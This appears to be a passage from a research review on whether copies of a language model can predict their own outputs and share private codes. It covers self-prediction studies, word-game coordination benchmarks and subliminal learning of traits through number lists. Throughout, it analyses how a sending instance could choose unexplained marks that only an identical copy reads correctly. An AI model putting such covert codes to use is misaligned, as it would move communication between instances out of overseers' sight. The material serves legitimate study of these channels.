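A sender benefits from being able to predict what difference a change in its message would make. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested this ability, among others. In one type of question, a model is given a prompt and an edited version of it, and predicts whether its answer would change. To check the prediction, the researchers run the model several times on each version and compare the most common answers.

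In one school arithmetic problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times as much, and the model has to give their combined weight. Alex weighs 498 pounds, so the answer is 623. The edited version adds in brackets that "in this dataset, Alex's recorded weight is 497 lb", which would make the total 622.

| Model | Forecast | Runs in which the edit changed the answer to 622 |
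|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | no change | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no change | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no change | 3 of 10 |

All three models justified the forecast in almost the same way, saying that the remark contradicted the problem and that they would do the calculation. That is a good way to solve the problem, but in the actual runs GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually identified the contradiction and then gave priority to the recorded weight.

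Opus 4.7's forecast of "no change" counted as correct because its most common answer stayed at 623. But B reads a message only once, and a sender relying on that forecast would have been wrong in 3 runs out of 10.

Zeng and colleagues describe several more of Opus 4.7's mistakes. In one, the model estimated a 0.92 probability that its code for a certain task would call at least one of a list of built-in functions, but only 1 of 5 samples did. A true rate of 0.92 would produce a count that low in about one of every 5,000 sets of five samples, so chance does not explain the gap. The model's explanation mentioned the alternative that it used in the other four samples, but treated it as unusual.

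In another case, the model had to say which of three parts of a prompt most affected its answer to a puzzle. It chose an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested, but it had ignored that instruction in all five runs with the full prompt. Removing the requirement to convert the answer into hours changed the answer in all five runs.

The researchers picked these cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common such failures are. They do suggest one source of error, since each forecast follows from what the prompt says or what a good answer would look like, and the model's behaviour differs from both. A sender that judges its own note in this way would tend to overestimate how closely its copy will follow the note's instructions.

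### Comparing forecasts with a simple rule

A high score can be easy to get. If an edit changes a model's answer in only 5% of cases, a forecaster that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule, based only on the model's average behavior, from the forecaster's score. The rule predicts the more common answer to a yes-or-no question and the average value for a probability. They call the difference skill, which ranges from −1 to 1.

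A sender has zero skill if its forecast is no better than one based only on how often its copies usually do the thing in question. Among 18 models tested on nine types of question, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, at 0.147. Rephrasing the questions for six leading models changed the mean score by at most 0.020.

Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train three open models on questions about their own behaviour. Average skill improved in all three. But the size of the average depends heavily on two of the nine question types. One requires the model to write out its whole predicted output, and the other requires an edit that would change its answer. The simple rule scores zero on both, so any success counts as skill. The last two columns below give the average over the other seven types, calculated from the results for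 each type.

| Model | All nine, before training | All nine, after | Other seven, before training | Other seven, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | −0.104 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | −0.013 | −0.002 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | −0.027 | −0.001 |

On these seven types, training brought the models up to the level of the simple rule but, on average, no further. Zeng and colleagues attribute 38% of GPT-OSS's improvement in raw score, 45% of Llama's and 88% of Qwen's to better forecasts. They attribute the rest to more answers in the requested format, since an answer in the wrong format received the worst possible score.

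After training, all three models beat the simple rule at choosing which of three added instructions was most likely to change their answer, with skill between 0.074 and 0.112. This result, which is not visible in the averages, is more encouraging for a sender, because a sender that has drafted several notes faces a similar choice and needs only to rank them.

### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

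None of these scores shows whether having the weights helps a model predict its own outputs, so Binder and colleagues tested this in 2024. They trained a model, M1, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, each pairing a question such as "what would be the second character of your response?" with the true answer. They then trained a different model, M2, on the same number of examples of M1's behaviour. Both models predicted M1's behaviour on six kinds of task absent from the training. If the predictions depended only on the examples, M1 should have had no consistent advantage.

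| Model whose behaviour was forecast | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the other model's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own outputs more accurately than the other model predicted them, so greater general ability cannot explain both results. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

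Training also made the models' probabilities more accurate. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second character of its answer is "a" with probability 0.7, and a good forecaster should say "a" about 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, training on its own behaviour reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, had an average error of 21.3 points. Llama's improvement is surprising because the training examples contained only its most likely answer each time, not how likely that answer was.

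After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, the researchers changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If GPT-4o had relied on a fixed set of memorised facts about itself, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

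Models' advantage in predicting themselves was limited. GPT-3.5 beat other models at predicting GPT-3.5's outputs by only 0.8 percentage points. The trained models also failed to predict properties of long outputs, and training on self-prediction did not clearly improve results on a test of whether a model could coordinate with itself.

Llama was right 74.5% of the time when predicting whether it would abandon its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?". GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. So the models had a large advantage in predicting their own short answers, where they were wrong about half the time, but none on this task, where they were much more accurate.

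### An outsider that is almost the same model

Different companies trained GPT-4o and Llama on different data. M1 might predict its own outputs better than M2 does only because the two models are very different. Testing this explanation requires an M2 that closely resembles M1.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, made such comparisons among 21 open models, with no special training. They measured each model's preferences directly, by comparing the probabilities it assigned to two sentences or two possible next words, and also by asking it questions, such as which of two sentences is better English. If a model can consult its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match another model's.

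Similar models would show some of this match anyway. The researchers therefore looked for an extra effect when a model is paired with itself. In simplified form, their analysis fits the equation

match(A, B) = a + b · similarity(A, B) + c · self,

where match(A, B) is the correlation between model A's answers and model B's probabilities, and self is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 if they are not. Privileged access would make c positive.

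In the grammar experiment, b was positive, so a model's answers carried information about similar models. But there was no sign of a positive c. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict, and the correlations were small, never above 0.25. Seed variants, which are models of the same design that started training from different random numbers, gave answers that matched each other's probabilities about as well as their own.

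The result was the same for next words. It held even for nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct answer that could make all the models agree. It also held when the analysis included only the larger models.

Sharing weights could still help despite this finding. If models predict each other's behaviour better the more similar they are, copies should do so best because they are identical. But seed variants have different weights. If they predict each other as well as copies do, the benefit comes from having learned the same things in the same way, and having exactly the same weights adds little.

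The result may not apply directly to the experiment by Binder and colleagues. Their models had been trained on thousands of examples of self-prediction, and without that training they also did poorly. The questions differed too. A model asked "Which sentence is better English?" may answer from what it has learned about grammar, without drawing on its own tendencies. Song and colleagues accept that another setting, such as one with larger models, might give a positive result. But their objection still stands, because Binder and colleagues did not compare M1 with a near-identical outsider.

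### Newer comparisons between models

Naphade and colleagues tested newer models without training them on self-prediction. On average, each model forecast its own behaviour better than the other models forecast it (p = 0.021). Qwen3-235B forecast itself much less well than the other models forecast themselves, but still better than they forecast it. However, the comparison was with an average over other models, most of them from different families, so similarity could still explain the advantage.

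Zeng and colleagues found that models did not consistently forecast their own behaviour better than other models could. They trained models to estimate how often an edit would change an answer, then had them make forecasts for each other. Qwen3-8B forecast Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each forecast their own behaviour better than the other did. On Qwen's behaviour, Qwen's skill was 0.129 and GPT-OSS's was 0.067. On GPT-OSS's behaviour, GPT-OSS's skill was 0.125 and Qwen's was 0.085.

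General ability may explain the first pair, since Llama was by far the weaker model before training. A strong model can compensate for not sharing weights with the model it predicts, at least when that model is weak. The second pair shows the same pattern as the results of Binder and colleagues, and the same doubt about similarity applies.

### What counts as privileged access

Researchers disagree about these results partly because they use different standards for introspection, the ability of a system to know its own states.

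- **A causal link.** Comşa and Shanahan proposed a deliberately undemanding standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). A model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the description. This does not require any advantage over outsiders.

- **Better than a trained outsider.** For Binder and colleagues, a model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with access to its training data does not. Their results on short answers meet a practical version of this standard, in which the outsider learns from examples of behaviour. Their results on changing an answer under challenge do not.

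- **Better than a near-identical outsider.** This is the standard in the study of grammar and next words, and the models there failed it. The advantages that Binder, Naphade and Zeng and their colleagues report have not yet faced a comparison of this kind.

- **Better than any outsider at the same cost.** In their paper on temperature, Song and colleagues require a process more reliable than anything a third party could do with equal or less computation. They compare the weaker, causal standard to calling it introspection when a person reads their own temperature from a thermometer.

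- **A representation of one's own states.** *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) requires privileged access and also second-order computation, meaning that the model has to represent something about its own internal representations, as in "my answer was a guess". None of the results described here establishes this.

The standard based on computation is awkward to apply to forecasts of behaviour. An outsider who can run M1 on the prompt can read off the second character of the reply. This is far more reliable than M1's forecast and takes about the same computation, because the forecasting question contains the whole prompt. On a strict reading, then, a forecast of a short output could hardly ever qualify as privileged access. The paper on temperature nevertheless cites the experiment by Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged access, which suggests that its authors have a narrower class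 of outsiders in mind. The strict reading is more useful for a sender, because A gains nothing by forecasting if it can start a test instance.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* shows that a test may not require even privileged access. In one earlier experiment, researchers labelled short descriptions of actions according to a model's internal activity, then had the model learn the labels from examples. The activity mostly tracked whether the action was wrong, so the model could have succeeded by judging the action. When the authors removed this connection by shuffling the labels used to define the pattern of activity, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

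A second experiment used prompts that contradicted what a model had learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to say which of three categories its internal response fell into. For one set of categories, Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time, while a simple classifier given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50%.

Second-order computation is a separate requirement. In the paper's example, a rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. The rule could be perfectly accurate without representing anything about itself. By this standard, the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues suggested would count as privileged access but not as second-order computation. A sender doesn't need second-order computation, because if A could simulate its own response to B's input and choose a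 mark accordingly, it would not matter whether A also represented the simulation as its own.

### From ordinary prompts to an unexplained mark

Most of these tests have a model predict its output to an ordinary prompt, such as a quiz question or a sentence to complete. The arithmetic problem comes closest to a message between copies, because the answer depends on how the model interprets a remark whose relevance is unclear. Suppose A passes the problem to B and includes the recorded weight as a curiosity, expecting B to ignore it. If both are instances of GPT-5.5, B will misread A's intent and use the recorded weight nine times in ten, even though they share the same model weights.

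A's task is harder than most of the tests in some respects. A test question contains the whole prompt, while A may have to guess part of B's context. A also has information that B lacks, and Christian and Mazor's results suggest that models can have difficulty ignoring such information. Finally, the researchers asked for each forecast, whereas A has to make one without being asked and then use it to choose its words.

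The accuracy figures also look low compared with the 80% threshold from the earlier examples, in which a misreading loses four times what a correct reading gains. Suppose A chooses its marks using a forecast that is right 74.5% of the time, as Llama's forecasts were about whether it would change its answer. The average result is then 0.745 − 4 × 0.255, or −0.275. Forecasts of other kinds of behaviour may be more or less accurate.

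But a sender can choose when to use the code, so good probability estimates can make up for low average accuracy. Suppose A's forecasts are right 95% of the time for half of its notes and 50% of the time for the rest. If A uses the code for every note, it loses an average of 0.375 per note. If it can tell the two groups apart and writes the uncertain half in plain English, it gains an average of 0.75 per coded note. The results on Llama's probabilities are therefore more relevant to a sender than its 48.5% accuracy, although they come from one small task and a specially trained model.

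Most models have learned the same facts and the same English, so one model can often predict how another will respond to an ordinary prompt. This general knowledge would help less with an arbitrary code, because ordinary language does not settle what an unexplained x means and two models may well tend to interpret it differently. Any privileged access a model has to its own tendencies would then matter more.

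None of these studies measured this directly. A suitable test would give a model many lists of unexplained marks in varied contexts and record how it reads them. The same model, a seed variant and an unrelated model would then predict those readings from the same information. If the model beat the unrelated one but not the seed variant, similar training would be enough to explain its advantage. The test would provide evidence that having exactly the same weights helps a sender only if the model also beat the seed variant.

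## Tests in which one instance must match or read another

Two copies might understand each other's messages even if neither could predict how the other would read them. A more direct test is to have one instance write a message and another act on it, and record how often the second gets it right. Some experiments leave out the message and ask both instances to make the same choice.

### What a decisive test would compare

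If copies do well at such a task, there are three possible explanations. The signal may have a public meaning that any competent reader would recognise. The two instances may have picked up similar habits from similar training. Or success may depend on having exactly the same weights. The comparison proposed earlier for self-prediction can separate these too, if a copy, a seed variant and an unrelated model each read A's message. With an unexplained code, the results should be:

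| If success depends on | Unrelated model | Seed variant | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| public meaning | high | high | high |
| similar training | low | high | high |
| identical weights | low | low | high |

The test also needs messages in plain English, which all three readers should understand about equally well. If copies have an advantage, it should show up with the list of x's and o's and mostly disappear with "repair the files that parse dates".

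These tests also need to vary the copies' contexts. Two copies with the same input may agree just because they share a leaning. If they still agree when B has project notes that A has never seen, either the leaning is very strong or A has allowed for the difference.

Some models write clearer messages than others, and some read more carefully, so a comparison between one pair of copies and one mixed pair can mislead. For two models M and N, a fairer measure of the benefit of sharing weights is

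½(M→M + N→N) − ½(M→N + N→M),

where M→N is the score when M writes and N reads. Each model writes once and reads once on each side of the subtraction, so general skill largely cancels out. The result can be negative, because copies whose writing and reading rules conflict always fail together and might each do better with a different partner.

### Messages that any reader could understand

In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) gave one instance of a model two words, such as "vessel" and "hotel", and told it which was the target. This instance wrote a description of each word. A second instance of the same model, the receiver, saw the words and descriptions and had to name the target. The experiment used each of 300 word pairs twice, once with each word as the target. A pair counted as a success only if the receiver was right both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of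 pairs, and a receiver that always chose the first word would never succeed.

When the sender could write anything, the seven models succeeded on between 69% and 100% of the pairs, and five of them on more than 90%. But senders often wrote something like "this is the target", which any model that reads English could act on, so these scores are evidence of a shared language rather than a shared arbitrary code. Shirnin and Kudelya left mixed pairs out of this condition because successful decoding would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary instruction-following.

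The lowest scorer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, succeeded on 56% of near-synonym pairs, such as "creator" and "maker", but on about 75% of the other pairs. An explicit label works equally well for any two words, so this model probably relied partly on information the descriptions gave about the words.

Most of the models did much worse when they were told not to use noticeable signals. Under that restriction, pairs of copies did better than pairs of models from different families. But the comparison used only 30 word pairs, chosen because every model had already succeeded on them when paired with a copy of itself.

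In the similar Heads-Up task from Naphade and colleagues, a model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh instance of the same model has to guess the word from the clues alone. Ten models scored between 91% and 99%. The paper describes the clues as indirect, with synonyms and antonyms excluded, but the prompt in its appendix forbids only the secret word, so a clue could come close to a dictionary definition.

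Naphade and colleagues suggest that if a model guesses better from its own clues than from other models' clues, it may be using knowledge of its own associations. They ran their tasks across models, but the average advantage described earlier combines Heads-Up with the three other tasks, so it doesn't establish that a model guesses better from its own clues. The scores are also so high that the clues were probably easy for almost any reader, which would leave little room for a model to do better with its own.

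Another possible test is to have one instance compress a passage and a fresh instance try to restore it. It would suggest a private code if copies could restore a compressed text that other capable models couldn't. Successful restoration by a copy isn't enough, because people can also expand "mtg tmrw 3pm", and a model might restore a famous passage from memory after seeing its first few words.

### Codenames with the same and different partners

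Unlike these tests, word games allow a comparison between partners. In Codenames, a board shows 25 words, and only one member of a team, the codemaster, knows which words belong to the team. The codemaster gives a one-word clue and a number, such as "Hogwarts, 3", and the guesser picks the words that seem to fit. The team loses immediately if the guesser picks the word called the assassin.

Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024), in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, tested every pairing of four language models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Each pairing played 100 games in which a single team tried to find its nine words in as few turns as possible. A loss counted as 25 turns. The researchers also tested three older programs based on word vectors, which are lists of numbers learned from text. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors,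 so a program can measure how closely a clue relates to each word on the board.

The table gives averages calculated from the results for each pairing. Fewer turns are better.

| Players | Turns with an identical partner | Games lost | Turns with a different partner | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four language models | 10.5 | 15% | 10.9 | 17% |
| Three word-vector programs | 5.9 | 0% | 9.6 | 14% |

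The language models gained at most a little from playing with a copy. Scores varied so much from game to game that chance could easily explain a difference of 0.4 turns. GPT-4o's clues even worked better for Gemini (9.8 turns) than for another instance of GPT-4o (10.6). These models are now old, and newer ones might give a different result.

Much of the models' success comes from using word associations that people share. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, gave the clue "Hogwarts, 3" for "school", "spell" and "lion", and a copy picked all three. Many people who know the Harry Potter books would probably do the same. Stephenson and colleagues note that a word-vector program might give the clue "Perry" for "Mexico" and "berry". This clue would baffle most people, but an identical program can easily interpret it.

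The word-vector programs therefore come closer to using an arbitrary code, and they benefit much more from having identical partners. But one of them, GloVe, did almost as well with a partner that had similar associations as with an identical one. It took 5.2 turns with itself and 5.4 with Combined, a guesser that joins GloVe's vectors to those of the third program, Word2Vec. With Word2Vec alone as the guesser, GloVe took 12.2.

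Mismatched pairs can repeat the same errors. According to *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game* (2024), earlier Codenames programs kept no memory of how their partner had responded. After a wrong guess, the codemaster might give the same clue again because it still ranked that clue highest.

### From familiar associations to remote ones

In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) varied how familiar the associations were. In the board game Decrypto, two partners share a numbered list of four keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. One partner gets a three-digit code, such as 2-3-4, and gives a hint for the keyword at each number, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The other partner has to work out the code from the hints, while an opponent who can't see the keywords also tries to guess it.

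Lupu and colleagues built players from GloVe and Word2Vec word vectors. The sender picks each hint at random from the K words most similar to the keyword, after removing any that are closer to one of the other three keywords. The receiver matches each hint to the closest keyword in its own vectors. When K is small, the hints are familiar associations that most word vectors capture. Raising K adds more remote associations, which may depend on the particular set of vectors.

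Mixed pairs coordinated well when K was small but failed more often as it grew, and most of their games ended in misunderstandings once K was above 128. Identical pairs kept understanding each other as K grew. This is the pattern to look for in a decisive test, since the advantage of identical players grew as the hints moved away from public associations.

This happens because when the sender removes hints that are closer to another keyword, it makes the same comparison the receiver will make. If both use the same vectors and keywords, the sender has effectively computed the receiver's reading before choosing its message, so every remaining hint points to the right keyword.

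A language model has no comparably simple way to check a message unless it can run a test instance. Lupu and colleagues found that language models played Decrypto worse than these simple programs, so their far greater information about words did not make up for the lack of an exact check.

The result doesn't separate the effect of identical weights from that of similar training either, because GloVe and Word2Vec use different methods and were trained on different texts. A closer comparison would be to train GloVe twice on the same text from different random starting points and test whether the two versions could still communicate successfully when K was large.

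### Making the same choice without a message

Suppose two people each have to choose one of five American holidays and win a prize only if they choose the same one. They will do better if one option stands out to both. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such options, known as focal points. Copies of a model might use a focal point to settle on a code if they start with the same list of codes.

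Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with 14 questions and about 50 people in each city. In the "pick" version, participants chose an option. In "guess", they tried to name another participant's choice, and in "coordinate", two participants tried to choose the same option.

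The coordination index is the chance that two randomly selected participants made the same choice. If mⱼ of n participants chose option j, it is

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For example, if 90 runs of a model choose an x 63 times, a tick 18 times and an asterisk 9 times, the index is 0.53, which estimates the match rate of 0.54 calculated earlier for probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives the normalised index, here 1.6. Random choice would score about 1, and with five options, complete agreement would score 5.

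In their main comparison, Aharon and colleagues pooled seven open models and ran each question 90 times per model, with the options in three random orders. In the "pick" version, the models agreed more than people did. In the other two versions, they agreed about as much as people in Amsterdam but clearly less than people in Nottingham.

Results improved when they pooled only models from the same family. "Family" here means related models, such as Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, which have different weights. The average normalised indices were:

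| | People | Llama family | Qwen family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

(The paper also states that people still beat models from a single family in Nottingham when trying to match, which conflicts with its own figure for Llama.)

Most of the models' agreement appeared even when they weren't asked to match. Asking them to coordinate raised their scores by 0.15 to 0.29, while people's scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. People may have followed personal taste when simply picking, then set it aside when they had to match. The models seem to have agreed mainly because they had similar leanings, and only slightly because they reasoned about a partner.

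### Why similar models match more often

Some gain from using one family follows from arithmetic alone. Let p and q be the probabilities with which two models choose each option. If both choose independently, their copies match with probabilities Σpⱼ² and Σqⱼ², and a mixed pair matches with probability Σpⱼqⱼ. Because

Σpⱼ² + Σqⱼ² − 2Σpⱼqⱼ = Σ(pⱼ − qⱼ)² ≥ 0,

the copies' average match rate can never be lower than the mixed pair's. If one model chooses the x, tick and asterisk with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, copies of either match 54% of the time and a mixed pair only 29%. The same argument applies to families if p and q are the pooled probabilities for each family.

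Copies would have an advantage in a matching task even if neither knew it had a partner, so the advantage is not evidence that they know anything about each other. Its size only measures how far apart different models' leanings are.

The inequality doesn't carry over to messages, because the sender and receiver choose by different rules, which may not be compatible. This may partly explain why language models gained so little from identical partners in Codenames.

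### Focal points that move

The order of the options also affected the results. When asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to match mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. Two copies that always choose the first option will match if they see the same list. But if 90 runs are divided equally between three orders that begin with three different options, the normalised index is only 1.6 out of 5, even though every run chooses the first option.

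The order in which two copies see the possible codes can therefore affect whether they choose the same one. The habit can help them match if an operator gives both the same list in the same order, but it may not help if each copy writes its own list, because the two lists may start with different options.

Aharon and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B did not reliably improve matching and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. When told to think as someone from Nottingham, it often chose 1978 from a list of years because the local football club, Nottingham Forest, had won the league then. People mostly chose 2000 when guessing what someone else would pick.

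Simple instructions could make much more difference. When the prompt recommended the option most unlike the others, the models in the "pick" version nearly always chose Ontario, the only Canadian place on the list, which gave them a normalised index of 4.96. When trying to coordinate, they scored only 2.86, about the same as people did without the instruction. The same advice lowered the Qwen family's average for coordinating in Nottingham from 2.14 to 1.69. An instruction in both instances' contexts can create a focal point, but only if they interpret it the same way.

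Instructions to draw on local culture worked better, raising the pooled models' matching scores to the human level or above in both cities. These models came from three companies and had different weights, so shared instructions partly made up for their differences.

### Reading without the sender's information

In Codenames and Decrypto, the sender knows something the receiver doesn't, but the researchers did not compare pairs that had the same background information with pairs that had different information. Lupu and colleagues came closer to this comparison with two further tests based on Decrypto.

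One test gives a model the opponent's view of the game and asks it to guess the four keywords. A separate prompt reveals the keywords and asks the model what it thought they were before it learned them. A third reveals them and asks what a second opponent, who hasn't seen them, would think they were. In the strict version, the model passes only if the second or third answer matches the original guess. It has to work out what an instance without the keywords would say, even though its own context contains them.

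In the other test, the player who wrote the hints predicts the opponent's guess. This is close to A's position when it writes the note, because the player has to predict how someone without its information will read the hints. If it predicts that the opponent will guess correctly on almost every turn, it is probably reasoning as though the opponent could see the keywords too.

Lupu and colleagues report that the leading reasoning models of the time did significantly worse than older models on these tests. Exactly reproducing an earlier guess at four words is hard, and a model can fail to do so without misjudging what the other instance knows. The strict test would therefore be more informative for A if the model had to choose between two readings.

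### Whether the sender knows who will read

Even a clear advantage for copies wouldn't show whether the sender had used the fact that its reader was a copy. In Heads-Up, the prompt for clues is to describe the secret word, with no mention that anyone will guess it. In the focal-point study, the "coordinate" prompt identifies the partner only as "another LLM". The models could succeed by following their usual habits, without considering the reader's weights.

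An experimenter could test whether a sender adapts its code to its reader by telling it that a copy will read some of its messages and a different model will read the others. Both kinds of reader would then interpret all the messages. If each reader did better with the messages meant for it, the sender would have adapted its code. If the messages stayed the same, any advantage for copies would have to come from habits they share with the sender.

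## Signals that affect a copy without being understood

A signal can change what a copy does without either instance knowing it. Suppose A happens to end its note with the number 87, and seeing 87 makes any model with the weights θ in B's context slightly more likely to read x as "repair". The copies share this response, but A didn't choose the number for its effect, and B couldn't say what the number had done.

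Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured associations of roughly this kind in two Llama 3.1 models. Some prompts told the model that it loved a certain animal, and Velmurugan recorded how probable each of 1,110 numbers was as its next word. Others told it that it loved a certain number and then asked for its favourite animal. The first mapping, from animals to numbers, resembles an encoding rule, and the second resembles a reading rule. The correlation between the two averaged only 0.11 in the 8-billion-weight model and 0.08 in the 70-billion-weight model, so an accidental code this weak would be of little use in a single note.

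### Training a copy on numbers

Training a model on such signals can have a much larger effect. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a trait from a teacher model by training on data unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published a later version of their paper in April 2026.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual design of a subliminal learning experiment. A teacher model with an instruction such as "You love cats" in its context continues thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any continuation that contains anything but numbers. They then train a student, another instance of the same model, on the remaining continuations without the instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal. Before this training, the teacher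 and student are copies that differ only in their contexts.

According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, students of a teacher model that favoured owls mentioned owls over 60% of the time, against a baseline of about 12%. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that favourite animals and trees are very simple traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) later found the effect in a skill. A teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions, and training on those answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

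### How much the student's weights matter

Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed mainly between instances of the same model, and not between models trained from different starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this in more detail with small open models. They compared students that shared the teacher's base model to variants trained from different random seeds and to models of another design. Most of the tests described earlier lack this comparison.

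In the table below, a run counts as a clear effect if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median increase among those runs.

| Student's base model, compared with the teacher's | Runs with a clear effect | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| the same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| same starting weights, training data in another order | 47% | 6.0 |
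| different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Sharing a base model therefore made a large difference, although some transfer occurred without it. With a different training method, in which the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage. In 13 of 30 pairings of different models, the teacher had more effect than one built on the student's own base model.

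A copy is not always the best receiver of sampled numbers either. Tang and colleagues built teachers and students from versions of one model saved at different stages of its original training. Teachers built on the version from step 85,000 affected students built on later versions more than they affected students built on that same version. The model's abilities to transmit and to acquire a preference had developed separately, much as a model's rule for writing x need not match its rule for reading it.

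### The theorem about one small step

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0. Its liking for owls equals w₁, and its output on number lists equals w₁ + w₂. Training the teacher to like owls raises its w₁ to 0.1, so its output on number lists also rises to 0.1.

The student starts from the same weights and trains only to match that output. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the error. Both weights affect the output equally, so one step of the right size raises each to 0.05. The student now matches the teacher on number lists and has acquired half of the teacher's liking for owls. In a model with different starting weights, a change that produces the same output on number lists might reduce the liking for owls or leave it unchanged.

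In general, let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the outputs the student will imitate. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and one gradient step on the squared difference changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

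Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's, and it points partly the same way if the teacher's change affected those outputs at all. The argument doesn't require either model to represent the trait or to know that the outputs carry it.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), however, describes the theorem as a local result that does not guarantee the direction of later training steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examined those steps in a small image classifier with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started with the same weights as the teacher and trained only to reproduce the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

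The student still recognised 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its training steps pointed in a direction that improved digit recognition 78% of the time, but only very slightly. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. In this network, the overlap kept causing the transfer well after the first step.

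### Disputes about the mechanism

The theorem doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its instruction, because the teacher's weights haven't changed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. Training on the numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector while the teacher was writing, the students acquired almost none of the trait.

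Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, disagree in part. They found that students imitated a steering vector when the teacher had been steered with one, but not when the teacher had only been given an instruction. When they added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. Noise should weaken any link that depends on what the model has learned about cats and numbers. The increase therefore suggests that much of the signal depends on accidental features of the particular weights, although it doesn't rule out some contribution from meaning.

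According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the signal to the few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens.

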